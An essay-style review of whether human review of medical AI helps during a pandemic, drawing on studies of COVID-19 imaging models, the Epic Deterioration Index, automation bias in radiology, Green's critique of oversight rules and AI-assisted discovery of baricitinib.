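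With the model's help, the radiologists still made about ten errors per hundred scans, compared with four for the model alone. On accuracy in this test alone, it would have been better to leave them out. But all the patients had pneumonia, and the readers only had to say which kind, whereas a breathless patient in an emergency department may have heart failure or a blood clot in the lung. The model also had the advantage of scans that its own developers had collected, and many models lost accuracy elsewhere. The averages also don't show whether the radiologists rejected good advice or sensibly distrusted some of it. Finding out requires experiments with deliberately wrong advice.

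Other comparisons were closer. *Diagnostic Performance in Differentiating COVID-19 from Other Viral Pneumonias on CT Imaging* compared four readers with an AI classifier on 220 scans, 151 of them from COVID-19 patients. The readers rated their suspicion of COVID-19 on a scale with an undecided middle category. Their accuracy was 78 per cent when the researchers counted undecided scans as COVID-19 and 74 per cent when they counted them as something else. The classifier reached 79 per cent. Counting undecided scans as COVID-19 raised the readers' accuracy because most of the patients had the disease. Where it is rare, counting them as something else would probably be more accurate, so each hospital has to choose the rule for its own patients.

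Software could also be clearly worse than a person. In *Quantitative Evaluation of COVID-19 Pneumonia CT Using AI Analysis*, a program and a radiologist both had a sensitivity of 80.8 per cent, but the program's specificity was only 50 per cent and it raised far more false alarms.

How much a radiologist adds depends heavily on the radiologist. *The use of radiological imaging alongside reverse transcriptase PCR* describes a study in which seven radiologists read CT scans from 424 patients without knowing the laboratory results. Most were right in 79 to 90 per cent of cases, but one was right in 97 per cent and another in 53 per cent. One of the seven had a specificity of 7 per cent, which means they labelled nearly every uninfected patient as infected. A rule that a radiologist must approve each result would not account for these differences.

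On average, physicians read chest images more accurately with AI as an aid. Li, Pehrson and colleagues (2021), in *The Added Effect of Artificial Intelligence on Physicians' Performance*, reviewed 38 studies of chest images, mostly of lung nodules but including several on COVID-19. With AI, average sensitivity rose from 67.8 to 74.6 per cent and average specificity from 82.2 to 85.4 per cent. Results were mixed on whether beginners or experts gained more.

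Reading was also generally faster with AI. In one study in the review, staff at quarantine stations took a median of 35 minutes to assess a possible COVID-19 patient when AI read the images, and 153 minutes when it did not. The study did not report whether the faster readings were as accurate.

### When the radiologist is the source of the error

Radiologists also estimated what percentage of the lung COVID-19 had affected, which helps doctors judge how severe the disease is. People are poor at such estimates because they tend to compare one length, such as the width, and adjust too little for the other dimensions. A circle 80 per cent as wide as another has only 64 per cent of its area (0.8²), and a ball 80 per cent as wide as another has only about 51 per cent of its volume (0.8³). Someone who judges by width will overestimate, and more so on a CT scan, which shows a volume.

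Bercean, Birhala and colleagues (2023), in *Evidence of a cognitive bias in the quantification of COVID-19 with CT*, surveyed 40 Romanian radiologists using artificial images. The radiologists overestimated the affected area by about 10 percentage points when its shape was misleading. More experienced radiologists made smaller errors but still overestimated. In the reports of 109 real patients from two providers, the average overestimate was 15.8 points. Severity grades differ by about 15 to 25 points on average, so an error of this size could move a patient into a more serious grade.

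The team then ran a randomised trial at a hospital in Timișoara in February and March 2022. For a random half of the patients, software coloured the affected parts of the scan and suggested a percentage. For the other half, the radiologists saw a notice that AI help was unavailable. Two radiologists who did not take part in the trial marked the affected areas pixel by pixel, and a computer calculated the true percentages from their markings.

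The analysis covered 38 patients in each group. The radiologists overestimated by an average of 9.5 percentage points without AI and 1.0 with it.

The effect is large, but there are reasons for caution. The trial was small and took place at one hospital, whose staff already used the software. Some radiologists chose not to use it, and the trial did not record which of them did. The first author works for Rayscape, which sells the software. The article gives two dates for the trial's registration, one of them the day after enrolment ended. The trial measured how accurate the reports were, and more accurate reports may not have led to better treatment.

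If the result holds, the usual picture of oversight is misleading for this task. Suppose the software reports 30 per cent and the radiologist thinks it looks more like 40. If she substitutes her own figure, she brings back the error that the software removed. Her review is more useful if she checks the coloured areas, because she may recognise that some of the marked tissue is an old scar or fluid from heart failure. She should then correct the outline and let the software recalculate the percentage.

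Someone must still check the software, which had a typical error of about four points in the trial. Intuitive estimates are not a good way to check it, but the hospital could occasionally have two radiologists mark a sample of scans pixel by pixel, as in the trial. Clinicians must also still judge whether a patient with 30 per cent of her lung affected should move to intensive care, which depends on her breathing, age and wishes as well.

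### A risk score that hospitals used before validating it

The best-known risk score from the pandemic is the Epic Deterioration Index by Epic Systems, a large American supplier of electronic health records. It uses vital signs, blood tests and other data to score, from 0 to 100, the risk that a hospital patient will soon die or need intensive care or emergency treatment. The software recalculates the score every 15 minutes. Epic developed it with data from 2012 to 2016, so none of the patients had COVID-19.

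By April 2020, dozens of American hospitals were using the index on COVID-19 patients while many were still struggling to find out whether it worked, according to *'Err On The Side Of Patient Care'*, KFF Health News' summary of a report by the news site STAT. In IEEE Spectrum's *AI can help hospitals triage COVID-19 patients*, Epic said that six organisations had tested the index on about 3,000 patients with the disease and that it had performed well without changes. But there was no peer-reviewed evidence of its accuracy for any group of patients, and Epic had not published the details of the model.

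Reuter reports in *In scramble to respond to Covid-19, hospitals turned to models* that Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's health system, expected three times as many patients as its 1,000 beds could hold and was preparing a field hospital in an indoor running track. It had a pressing reason to want a score, because somebody would have to decide which patients were stable enough to go there.

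*Evaluating a Widely Implemented Proprietary Deterioration Index Model among Hospitalized Patients* (Singh, Valley and colleagues, 2021) compared the model's scores with what happened to patients. It covered 392 hospital stays of adults with COVID-19 between 9 March and 20 May 2020, all of which began outside intensive care. Clinicians did not see the scores during this period. This made the test more reliable, because treatment prompted by a high score could have prevented a crisis and made a correct warning look like a false alarm.

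In 103 of the 392 stays, the patient deteriorated, meaning they needed intensive care or a ventilator, or died. The index had an AUC (area under the curve) of 0.79. This is the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen patient who deteriorates above one who does not, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Singh and colleagues also examined a threshold of 68.8 for high risk. Of the patients who reached it, 74 per cent deteriorated. But its sensitivity was only 39 per cent, meaning the index would have flagged about 40 of the 103 patients in advance and missed the rest. The median warning time was 24 hours, though a quarter of the warnings would have come less than an hour and a half before the event.

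The results for the field hospital were also disappointing. Among patients whose score had stayed below 37.9 during their first 48 hours, 10 per cent later deteriorated. Singh told Reuter that the team did not think this was good enough to base a decision on. They would have considered using the score if the hospital had overflowed, but it never did.

A hospital can defend using the index to prompt a bedside check, which takes a few minutes and does little harm if the alarm is false. Reuter reports that Michigan's care teams came to use it this way. Sending someone to a field hospital because of a low score is riskier, since the patient may be further from help if the score is wrong. Singh and colleagues advise against reducing a patient's care because of the score alone.

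When staff respond to alarms, nothing prompts them to visit the 63 missed patients, so clinicians will find them only through ordinary rounds. A hospital that makes fewer rounds because it has a score loses this protection. Clinicians at the bedside can also consider how a patient has changed, while the index uses only the latest value of each measurement and can jump up and down within the hour.

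Later studies broadly confirmed the AUC. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* combined validations with 542,983 hospital encounters and also found 0.79. But how often an alarm was right varied widely. In a validation from 2024, only 14 per cent of the patients above a threshold of 54 deteriorated, compared with 74 per cent at Michigan's threshold. The studies counted events differently, but much of the gap probably comes from how often patients deteriorate overall. *Predicting Intensive Care Transfers and Other Unforeseen Events* found that patients deteriorated in 20.6 per cent of encounters with COVID-19 and 4.21 per cent of others. A nurse who learned in spring 2020 that the alarm was usually right would have needed to trust it less on an ordinary ward.

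Some faults show up only in data from many more patients than one clinician sees. Singh and colleagues found no evidence that the index worked less well for Black patients, but they had too few patients to rule it out. In *Validation of a Proprietary Deterioration Index Model and Performance in Hospitalized Adults*, Byrd, Southwell and colleagues (2023) studied a larger group of 13,737 patients and found that the index performed worse for people who identified as American Indian or Alaska Native.

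Hospitals could also decline to use a score at all. Of the 26 that answered Reuter's survey, 12 had used machine learning or automated decision systems in their pandemic response. Duke Health was among those that had not. Erich Huang, its chief officer for data quality, doubted that a model suited to last month's conditions would suit next month's. Deciding whether to use a score at all keeps humans in command, and it may have protected patients from bad scores better than asking busy doctors to second-guess each one. It also meant that Duke's doctors went without any correct warnings.

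### Reading without a radiologist

In a 2021 review, Li and colleagues wrote that no AI device yet diagnosed radiological images fully autonomously, although some already reordered the queue of scans without anyone checking the order. In 2022 the Lithuanian company Oxipit obtained European certification for ChestLink, which can autonomously report chest X-rays that show no abnormalities. *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* (Nash, Vaz and colleagues, 2026) discusses whether the United Kingdom could allow AI to report such images without human review.

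Autonomous chest X-ray software issues the report itself when it classifies an image as normal with high confidence, and leaves the rest to a radiologist. *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects* sets out the case for it. Radiologists are scarce, and only 1 to 20 per cent of preventive chest X-rays show any disease. Reading one normal image after another takes up most of a radiologist's time and may make her more likely to miss the rare abnormal one.

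Other systems draft a full report for a person to check. *A DeepSeek-powered AI system for automated chest radiograph interpretation in clinical practice* describes one called Janus-Pro-CXR, which produces a draft in about three seconds. The radiologist then pastes the draft into the hospital's reporting software and edits it. In the hospital's usual workflow, a junior doctor writes the report and a senior doctor checks and signs it. If the junior doctor pastes in the draft without much thought and the senior doctor trusts the junior, perhaps neither has read the scan independently, even though both their names are on the report.

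A model's error rate is hard to interpret without a human one for comparison. In *CXR-LLaVA*, which describes an earlier language model for chest X-rays, radiologists judged both the model's reports and the original human ones. They accepted 72.7 per cent of the model's reports and 84.0 per cent of the human reports with no more than minor changes. They rejected 22 per cent of the model's reports, which is far too many for unsupervised use, but they also rejected 12 per cent of the human reports.

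Radiologists also miss disease, so the fact that an autonomous system will miss some is not enough reason to object to it. If a hospital's own tests show that, among the X-rays the software clears, the software misses fewer abnormalities than the hospital's radiologists do, requiring a person to read those images again is hard to justify on safety grounds.

A pandemic weakens this argument. Take a hypothetical system that recognises 98 per cent of abnormal X-rays and clears 40 per cent of normal ones without a radiologist. In ordinary times, 100 of 1,000 X-rays are abnormal. The system clears 360 normal images and 2 abnormal ones, so about 0.6 per cent of its unsupervised reports are wrong. During a surge, 500 of 1,000 are abnormal. The system clears 200 normal images and 10 abnormal ones, so nearly 5 per cent of its unsupervised reports are wrong. It also saves radiologists less work, since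 it clears 210 images instead of 362. These figures assume that the software recognises the new disease as well as the old ones, and nobody would know whether it does in the first months.

An infected patient can have a normal X-ray. A radiologist who reads the referral may add a warning about this, which an automatic report of "normal" would lack.

On balance, a radiologist does not need to read every normal chest X-ray in ordinary times, provided that the hospital has tested the software on its own patients and radiologists regularly read a random sample of the images it clears. Without that sample, the hospital may never find the cases the software missed. When a new lung disease appears, the hospital should suspend autonomous reporting until it has tested the software again, even though radiologists will then be at their busiest. In a clinic with no radiologist, suspending the software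 would leave no specialist to read the X-rays. It may be better there to keep using the software, treat its reports as provisional, and have a clinician examine each patient before they go home or join a shared ward.

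## Do human reviewers catch the machine's errors under pandemic conditions?

A hospital that asks a radiologist to check every AI output relies on her to notice the wrong ones. Ordinary accuracy studies do not show how well she does this, because they average her responses to good and bad advice. Several research teams have therefore given doctors wrong advice on purpose. Many of them used mammograms. Reading these is similar to reading lung scans during a surge, because both require an expert to search a long series of grey images for a faint abnormality.

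### What reviewers do with wrong advice

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. The radiologists believed a new AI system was suggesting the ratings, but there was no such system. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust them, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

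| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists rated fewer than half of the images correctly when the suggestion was wrong. Inexperienced radiologists were the most likely to follow a suggestion that overstated how suspicious an image was.

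The figures do not show how the same radiologists would have rated these images without any suggestion. Sánchez (2026) also points out in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of such experiments, that software in clinical use is wrong far less often than in 12 of 40 cases, and that no patient's treatment depended on the ratings. It is hard to say which way these differences bias the result. Radiologists may be more careful with real patients, but the experiment's frequent errors gave them more chances to notice that something was wrong.

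Experience protected readers better in another task. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for aneurysms, which are bulges in the brain's arteries. On scans where the software wrongly marked an aneurysm, inexperienced readers rated the scan "unremarkable" 23 per cent of the time with AI and 63 per cent without it. Very experienced readers did so 63 per cent of the time with or without AI. Each percentage is based on only 30 ratings.

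Unlike a false alarm, a missed disease leaves no mark for the reader to examine, and the reader may take the absence of a mark as an all-clear. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study in which ten readers from British breast screening examined 60 cases with and without AI. For cancers the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity was 71 per cent without AI and 39 per cent with it. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that with AI they also looked at these cancers less often and for less time. The study was small and deliberately included many AI errors. Still, an unmarked pneumonia on a lung scan is the same kind of error, and it can send an infectious patient to the wrong ward.

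*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) reports the experiment closest to conditions on a COVID-19 ward. Between April 2022 and January 2023, 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states assessed written cases of acute respiratory failure. Each case included symptoms, examination findings, laboratory results and a chest X-ray. The clinicians judged how likely the patient was to have pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease.

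The clinicians diagnosed two cases alone and six with predictions from an AI model. Three of the predictions came from a reasonably accurate model and three from one that the researchers had deliberately biased. For example, one biased model gave a high probability of pneumonia to any patient aged 80 or over. A random half of the clinicians also saw a saliency map, or heatmap, of the X-ray.

Without AI, the clinicians were right 73.0 per cent of the time. The accurate model raised this by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 with heatmaps. The biased model lowered it by 11.3 points, or by 9.1 with heatmaps, but the difference between these two losses could easily be due to chance. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the heatmaps showed that the biased model relied on irrelevant features, such as the low bone density of patients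 over 80. Most clinicians apparently did not draw the right conclusion from this.

Jabbour and colleagues' result also shows that evidence from outside the image does not reliably protect clinicians against a bad model. The biased model misled them even though they had the symptoms and laboratory results. Its harm was about four times as large as the accurate model's benefit. If these averages held on a ward, a model without heatmaps would do more harm than good once more than about one in five of its predictions were biased in this way (2.9 / (2.9 + 11.3) ≈ 0.20).

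### Rejecting good advice

Under-reliance is easy to overlook because wrongly rejecting an alarm looks like good independent judgement until the patient gets worse. To observe it, researchers need cases in which the software correctly disagrees with the doctor.

In *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection*, Cırıl, Yıldız and Akarca (2026) showed 20 chest X-rays to 231 doctors who worked in Turkish emergency departments. The doctors said whether they saw a pneumothorax, which is air between the lung and the chest wall that can make the lung collapse. They then saw each image again with the software's annotation, which was correct every time. Doctors missed a pneumothorax in 339 responses. In 128 of these (38 per cent), they did not order a CT scan after the software marked it.

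The survey did not ask for a second diagnosis, so some of the 128 may have accepted the alert without wanting a scan. About 30 per cent of all responses also contained contradictory answers. The 38 per cent figure is therefore rough, but a substantial share of correct warnings apparently did not change a wrong decision.

Something similar may happen with language models. Sánchez, whose search ran to August 2026, discusses a randomised trial in which 50 physicians worked through written cases with their usual reference sources. Those who could also use GPT-4, a model from 2023, had a median diagnostic reasoning score of 76 per cent, compared with 74 per cent for the others, a difference that chance could explain. GPT-4 alone scored 92 per cent.

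The physicians had access to better answers than their own but barely improved. They may have dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression, or asked the model poor questions, but the trial did not test these explanations. It used only six cases and cannot rule out a modest benefit. Newer models are more accurate than GPT-4, but greater accuracy would not help a doctor who dismisses their suggestions.

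Doctors can also trust a language model too much. In another randomised trial in Sánchez's review, 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on using AI could consult a language model on six cases. For some of them, the researchers put serious errors into the model's advice on three of the cases. These physicians reasoned less accurately than those who received the unaltered advice. The course did not prevent the problem but may have reduced it; the trial had no untrained group for comparison.

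Whether reviewers defer to the machine seems to depend on a few conditions. Automation bias was strongest when the advice came before the reviewer had settled on an answer, when earlier advice had been right, and when the reviewer was inexperienced. Doctors in the Turkish study had committed to an answer before they saw the software's, and many kept to it. This reading is tentative because none of the experiments varied these conditions against each other. The effect may also not depend on the adviser being a machine. Sánchez mentions an experiment in which the same wrong advice harmed physicians' accuracy about equally whether they thought it came from an AI or from a human expert.

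### When people and AI do better together

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. It reports differences as Hedges' *g*, roughly the difference between two averages in standard deviations. On average, people with AI did clearly better than people alone (*g* = 0.64), but worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI (*g* = −0.23, 95 per cent confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07).

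The result depended heavily on who was better to begin with. When people outperformed the AI, the combination beat both (*g* = 0.46), and when the AI outperformed people, adding them made its results worse (*g* = −0.54). Two tasks from one of the experiments illustrate this:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying pictures of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

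Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task can also tell when to trust the AI, unlike people who are bad at it. This is a problem for oversight because hospitals mostly buy software for tasks where they hope it will outperform their staff. At the start of a pandemic, however, nobody knows whether the software or the radiologist is better at recognising the new disease, and the answer may vary from scan to scan. *Collaborative strategies for deploying artificial intelligence to complement physician diagnoses* tested physicians and a model on chest X-rays for acute respiratory distress syndrome, and found that physicians were more accurate on the images where the model had low confidence.

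The average combines very different experiments, some with doctors and others with students or paid online workers, and their results varied widely. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* reanalysed the same 74 papers and found that most had overlooked ways of helping participants learn, such as telling them whether their answers were right. Experiments that gave this feedback had somewhat better results, though the evidence for a difference was tentative. A doctor who never learns what became of her patients is in a similar position to the participants who got no feedback.

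### When review removes errors and when it adds them

A simple model shows how automation bias and under-reliance combine. It needs three quantities:

- *e* is the share of the AI's outputs that are wrong.
- *c* is the share of those errors that the reviewer corrects.
- *o* is the share of the AI's correct outputs that the reviewer wrongly overturns.

After review, the uncorrected errors remain and the reviewer has added some of her own:

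remaining error = *e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*o*.

Review reduces the number of errors only if she corrects more than she adds, so *ec* must exceed (1 − *e*)*o*. If *o* is above zero, this is the same as

*c*/*o* > (1 − *e*)/*e*.

The rarer the AI's errors, the better a reviewer has to be to correct more errors than she introduces. In an invented example, a reviewer checks 1,000 scans and wrongly overturns 2 per cent of the AI's correct outputs. She corrects 70 per cent of its errors when she has enough time and 25 per cent when she is rushed.

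| AI errors before review | Reviewer | AI errors left | Errors she adds | Total after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 140 (*e* = 14%) | Careful | 42 | 17 | 59 |
| 140 (*e* = 14%) | Rushed | 105 | 17 | 122 |
| 20 (*e* = 2%) | Careful | 6 | 20 | 26 |
| 20 (*e* = 2%) | Rushed | 15 | 20 | 35 |

A careful review of the weaker software's outputs removes 81 errors, while a rushed one removes only 18. Even the careful reviewer introduces more errors than she corrects when she uses the better software. The share of errors she corrects is 35 times the share of correct outputs she overturns, and it would have to be at least 49 times that share to offset the errors she introduces.

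At two minutes per scan, the careful review takes about 33 hours, or four eight-hour shifts. With the weaker software, it prevents an error roughly every 25 minutes, which is probably a good use of a radiologist's time. With the better software, the same review results in six more errors than skipping it would.

Haste may also make a reviewer overturn more correct outputs. With the weaker software, one who corrects 25 per cent of the errors does more harm than good once she overturns about 4 per cent of the correct outputs.

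Dratsch and colleagues' percentages can serve as rough values for *c* and *o*. The purported AI was wrong in 30 per cent of the test images. Very experienced radiologists corrected 45.5 per cent of these errors and gave a wrong rating to 17.7 per cent of the images with a correct suggestion, which gives an overall error rate of about 29 per cent. For inexperienced radiologists the same calculation gives about 38 per cent, so by this measure they would have done better to accept every suggestion. The measure is strict, because it counts a rating one step away from the correct one as an error even if the patient would have received the same care.

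The model also weights all errors equally, which doctors rarely do. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024), three Swedish radiologists read the mammograms of 758 women, half of whom had cancer, first without AI and at least six weeks later with it. With AI, they missed 95 cancers instead of 72 but recalled 53 healthy women for further tests instead of 124, so their total errors fell from 196 to 148. But if missing a cancer is more than about three times as bad as a false alarm, the radiologists did worse with AI, because they missed 23 more cancers in exchange for 71 fewer false alarms.

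A hospital can't calculate *c* and *o* from the share of outputs its doctors override. If they override 3 per cent, they may be correcting real errors or overturning correct outputs. To find out, the hospital has to establish the right diagnosis for a sample of cases, including those in which the doctor agreed with the software.

### Workload, fatigue and unfamiliar staff

No experiment described here measured *c* and *o* on a COVID-19 ward during a surge. The CT trial in Timișoara took place during the pandemic, but it compared average accuracy with and without software and did not record whether radiologists caught the software's individual errors. The 25 per cent figure for a rushed reviewer is therefore an assumption, and the real value could be higher or lower.

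There are good reasons to expect human review to get worse in a pandemic. In a joint statement, five radiology societies warn that automation bias may be stronger when a radiologist is tired or when there are too few radiologists to supervise the software, but they give no measurements (Brady, Allen and colleagues, 2024, *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*). Fatigue, interruptions and heavy caseloads are known to make people less vigilant, but the experiments that gave doctors wrong advice did not vary how long they had been working.

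AI can itself make readers faster. In the Swedish study, the average time for two radiologists to read an examination fell from 21 seconds without AI to 13 with it. The radiologists may not have needed all the extra time they took without AI, but some of it may have helped them notice cancers that they missed with AI. Memory could also have affected the reading times, since they read the same images twice, though six weeks apart.

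A surge also changes how common the disease is. The radiologists who originally read the 758 mammograms in ordinary screening, where cancer is rare, found 61 per cent of the cancers with a specificity of 98 per cent. The study's radiologists, reading without AI, found 81 per cent with a specificity of 67 per cent. Al-Bazzaz and colleagues think the study's readers gradually noticed how many of the women had cancer and unconsciously became quicker to raise an alarm. The comparison isn't perfect, since the original radiologists also knew about the women's symptoms and earlier biopsies.

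The AI's threshold was set for ordinary screening, and using it moved the radiologists back towards ordinary behaviour, with a sensitivity of 75 per cent and a specificity of 86 per cent. During an epidemic wave, this could be harmful. A doctor who knows that half of her waiting patients are infected has good reason to treat a faint shadow as suspicious. If the software still has the threshold from a quiet month, its result may persuade her to dismiss the shadow. After the wave, doctors who have got used to seeing the disease everywhere could have the opposite problem.

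During COVID-19, hospitals also moved staff from other departments to wards that treated infected patients. None of the experiments tested such staff. The closest comparison is with inexperienced readers, who did worst with wrong advice in both the mammography and the aneurysm studies. But a heart surgeon moved to a COVID-19 ward is an experienced doctor, who may know a lot about breathless patients and little about the software. No study shows whether that would make the surgeon defer to the software or ignore it.

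A new disease might also make doctors more suspicious of software trained on earlier diseases, and so more likely to under-rely on it. A hospital that worries only about automation bias could then increase under-reliance by telling its staff to be sceptical.

### Skills after routine use

In the model, *c* is constant for each reviewer, but regular use of AI may change it. Sánchez reports a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues of colonoscopy, a camera examination of the bowel for growths. Four Polish centres had introduced software to mark possible adenomas, which are growths that can turn into cancer. The study compared 795 colonoscopies from the three months before the software was introduced with 648 from the three months after. Nineteen experienced doctors performed all of these colonoscopies without the software.

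The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of colonoscopies before AI was introduced, and in 22.4 per cent of those performed without AI afterwards. The fall of 6.0 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained after the researchers adjusted for other differences.

The doctors may have come to rely on the software's marks and looked less carefully without them. But the study did not assign patients or periods at random, so different patients, the season or other changes at the centres could explain part of the fall. Three months is also too short to show whether a loss of skill lasts. Sánchez found no other direct evidence of lost skill, so nobody knows whether radiologists who read lung scans would be affected.

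Suspending autonomous reporting of normal chest X-rays when a new lung disease appears may not be enough if radiologists have lost skill. They would have to read those images without the software after months or years with less practice.

### Green's case against oversight rules

Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, argues that requiring a person to review an algorithm's output can do more harm than good. He examined 41 policy documents, including laws, official guidance and manuals for two kinds of risk score. Of these, 20 restrict fully automated decisions, 14 stress that a person must have discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human input.

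Green thinks each of these requirements fails. An agency can avoid a ban on solely automated decisions by adding someone who approves everything. Giving that person discretion helps only if she knows when to use it, and most of the evidence he cites shows that people override algorithms in the wrong cases. London police judged face-recognition matches to be correct about three times as often as they actually were. American judges had the opposite problem and often overrode recommendations to release defendants. As for "meaningful" review, explanations often fail to help people spot errors, and training does not eliminate automation bias.

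He then argues that ineffective review makes bad systems easier to adopt. Officials who doubt an algorithm may approve it anyway because they expect a reviewer to catch its mistakes. When something goes wrong, the algorithm's makers can blame the reviewer. After a faulty face-recognition match led Detroit police to arrest an innocent man, the chief of police blamed the investigation rather than the software, although he had admitted that the software was wrong 96 per cent of the time.

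Green also finds a contradiction in asking people to override algorithms often. If an agency doesn't trust an algorithm without frequent corrections, it should improve the algorithm or stop using it. He cites a Wisconsin court that allowed judges to consult a risk score when sentencing, and upheld one sentence partly because the judge would have imposed it without the score. But a score is useful only if it changes some sentences, so it has to be good enough to justify those changes.

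He instead proposes what he calls institutional oversight, which has two stages. An agency must first justify in writing why an algorithm is suitable for the decision at all, and show evidence that any planned human review works and that the algorithm improves people's decisions. The public must then be able to examine this justification, and the agency may not use the algorithm until a democratic review has approved it.

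Green uses "human oversight" to mean only a person's judgement at the moment when an algorithm produces a result. In the wider sense of the term, his proposal is a form of oversight, with humans in command. He would still allow review of individual cases, but an agency would have to show that it works before relying on it.

### Replies to Green

One objection to Green is that he is too pessimistic about reviewers. He himself cites a child-welfare office whose staff overrode many of an algorithm's errors. Vaccaro and colleagues' results also suggest that human judgement helps when people outperform the AI, as they may well do when a disease is new and the training data are poor.

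Breast screening provides the best evidence that doctors and AI can work well together in routine care. Sánchez describes a Swedish trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported reading or to the usual reading by two radiologists. With AI, radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women instead of 5.0, and had 44 per cent less reading to do. Cancers that appeared between screening rounds were no more common. The trial had no group in which the AI decided alone, so it can't show how much the radiologists' review contributed, and it doesn't refute Green. But it shows that a combination of doctors and AI can be tested as a whole before a country adopts it, which is close to what Green asks for.

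Another objection is that if software is wrong in 14 per cent of cases and a hospital has nothing better, even the rushed reviewer in the model prevents 18 errors that would occur without review. Green would answer that the hospital should first ask whether it should use the software at all. This is persuasive when doctors can manage without the software, but less so when there are no laboratory tests and the only alternative is guessing. Review may also be worth having for the patient's dignity, even if it does not reduce errors.

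Institutions also make bad decisions. Sánchez recounts that hundreds of American hospitals used a model for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, before anyone had independently evaluated it. When researchers tested the model, they found that it missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and that about 88 per cent of its alarms were false. Doctors who saw one alarm at a time could not have discovered this. The case is a reason not to trust institutions blindly, but it also supports Green's demand for evidence, because a test before adoption would probably have revealed the problem.

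Johann Laux, who researches human oversight at the University of Oxford, would similarly like researchers to test whether overseers can follow the instructions they receive. On an Oxford Internet Institute podcast in February 2026, he said that people trust an AI system more when they hear that a human is in the loop, and that this trust is misplaced if the human is ineffective. He concedes that such testing is slow and expensive, and that a checklist is much cheaper.

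The most serious difficulty with Green's proposal in a pandemic is the time it takes. In spring 2020, hospitals adopted risk scores within weeks, while a public justification and a democratic vote could take months. Many imaging models were unfit for clinical use, so delaying them would have done little harm, but waiting would also have delayed any that worked.

A short trial before adoption could provide some of the evidence Green demands. Each doctor who will be on duty could read 200 past scans, 40 of them with a wrong output from the software. At two minutes a scan, this would take each doctor less than seven hours. A doctor who corrects 28 of the 40 errors has an estimated *c* of 70 per cent, give or take about 14 percentage points, which is precise enough to distinguish her from someone who corrects 25 per cent. In the first weeks of a new disease, there may not yet be 200 scans with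 a confirmed diagnosis. A hospital that uses the software anyway should say publicly that it does not know whether its doctors can catch the errors, and set a date for finding out.

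## What must people decide when AI searches for treatments?

A drug candidate normally has to pass months of tests before doctors prescribe it, whereas a radiologist may have a minute to catch a wrong reading. People can therefore let AI propose any candidate and rely on laboratories and clinical trials to catch the errors, but only if they make several other decisions well, most of them before or after the software produces its list.

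### From a target to a prescription

Researchers first choose a target, usually a protein whose activity a drug could change. AI helps by extracting links between genes, drugs and diseases from thousands of papers. Stanford HAI's *Treating COVID-19* (2020) describes how a Stanford University team did this and arrived at TMPRSS2, a human protein that helps the virus enter cells. Biologists still have to judge whether blocking the protein would make patients better. If they are wrong, a drug can block the protein completely without helping patients.

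Software then ranks the candidates. The Stanford team simulated how well 18 molecules would bind to TMPRSS2 and compared the best ones with existing drugs. Other programs look for missing links in a network of drugs, proteins and diseases. As *Pattern Recognition Algorithms in Pharmacogenomics and Drug Repurposing* explains, they connect a drug to a disease if the known links form a suitable pattern. Someone has to decide how far down the list to look, because a good drug just below the cut-off may be missed.

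Experts choose a few candidates from the list, considering factors the score may leave out, such as side effects and whether a safe dose is high enough to work. A poor choice can waste months of laboratory work. Researchers then test whether each drug does in cells what the software predicted. Cells in a dish have no immune system or liver, so people have to judge how far a promising result applies to patients.

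In a clinical trial, researchers randomly assign patients to the drug or to a comparison treatment and count who recovers and who dies, without using the AI's prediction. A bad candidate puts participants at risk and uses up patients who could have helped to test a better drug. After the trial, a regulator decides whether to approve the drug, and a mistake at this stage can harm thousands of people. A doctor then decides whether to prescribe it to a patient who may be older or sicker than the participants were.

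### The search that led to baricitinib

The best-known success is baricitinib, an arthritis drug that BenevolentAI, a drug-discovery company in London, proposed as a COVID-19 treatment in February 2020. The company's staff describe the search in detail in *Expert-Augmented Computational Drug Repurposing Identified Baricitinib as a Treatment for COVID-19* (Smith, Oechsle and colleagues, 2021). They wrote it after the drug had succeeded, so it may make the search look tidier than it was.

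People made some of the most important choices before anyone ran a query. According to *The AI-Assisted Identification and Clinical Efficacy of Baricitinib* (Richardson, Robinson and colleagues, 2022), the scientists wanted an approved drug that would calm the "cytokine storm", an excessive immune reaction behind many early deaths, and also make it harder for the virus to infect cells. BenevolentAI's knowledge graph focused on human biology, so the scientists looked for drugs that act on human proteins the virus exploits. This ruled out drugs that attack the virus's own proteins, such as remdesivir.

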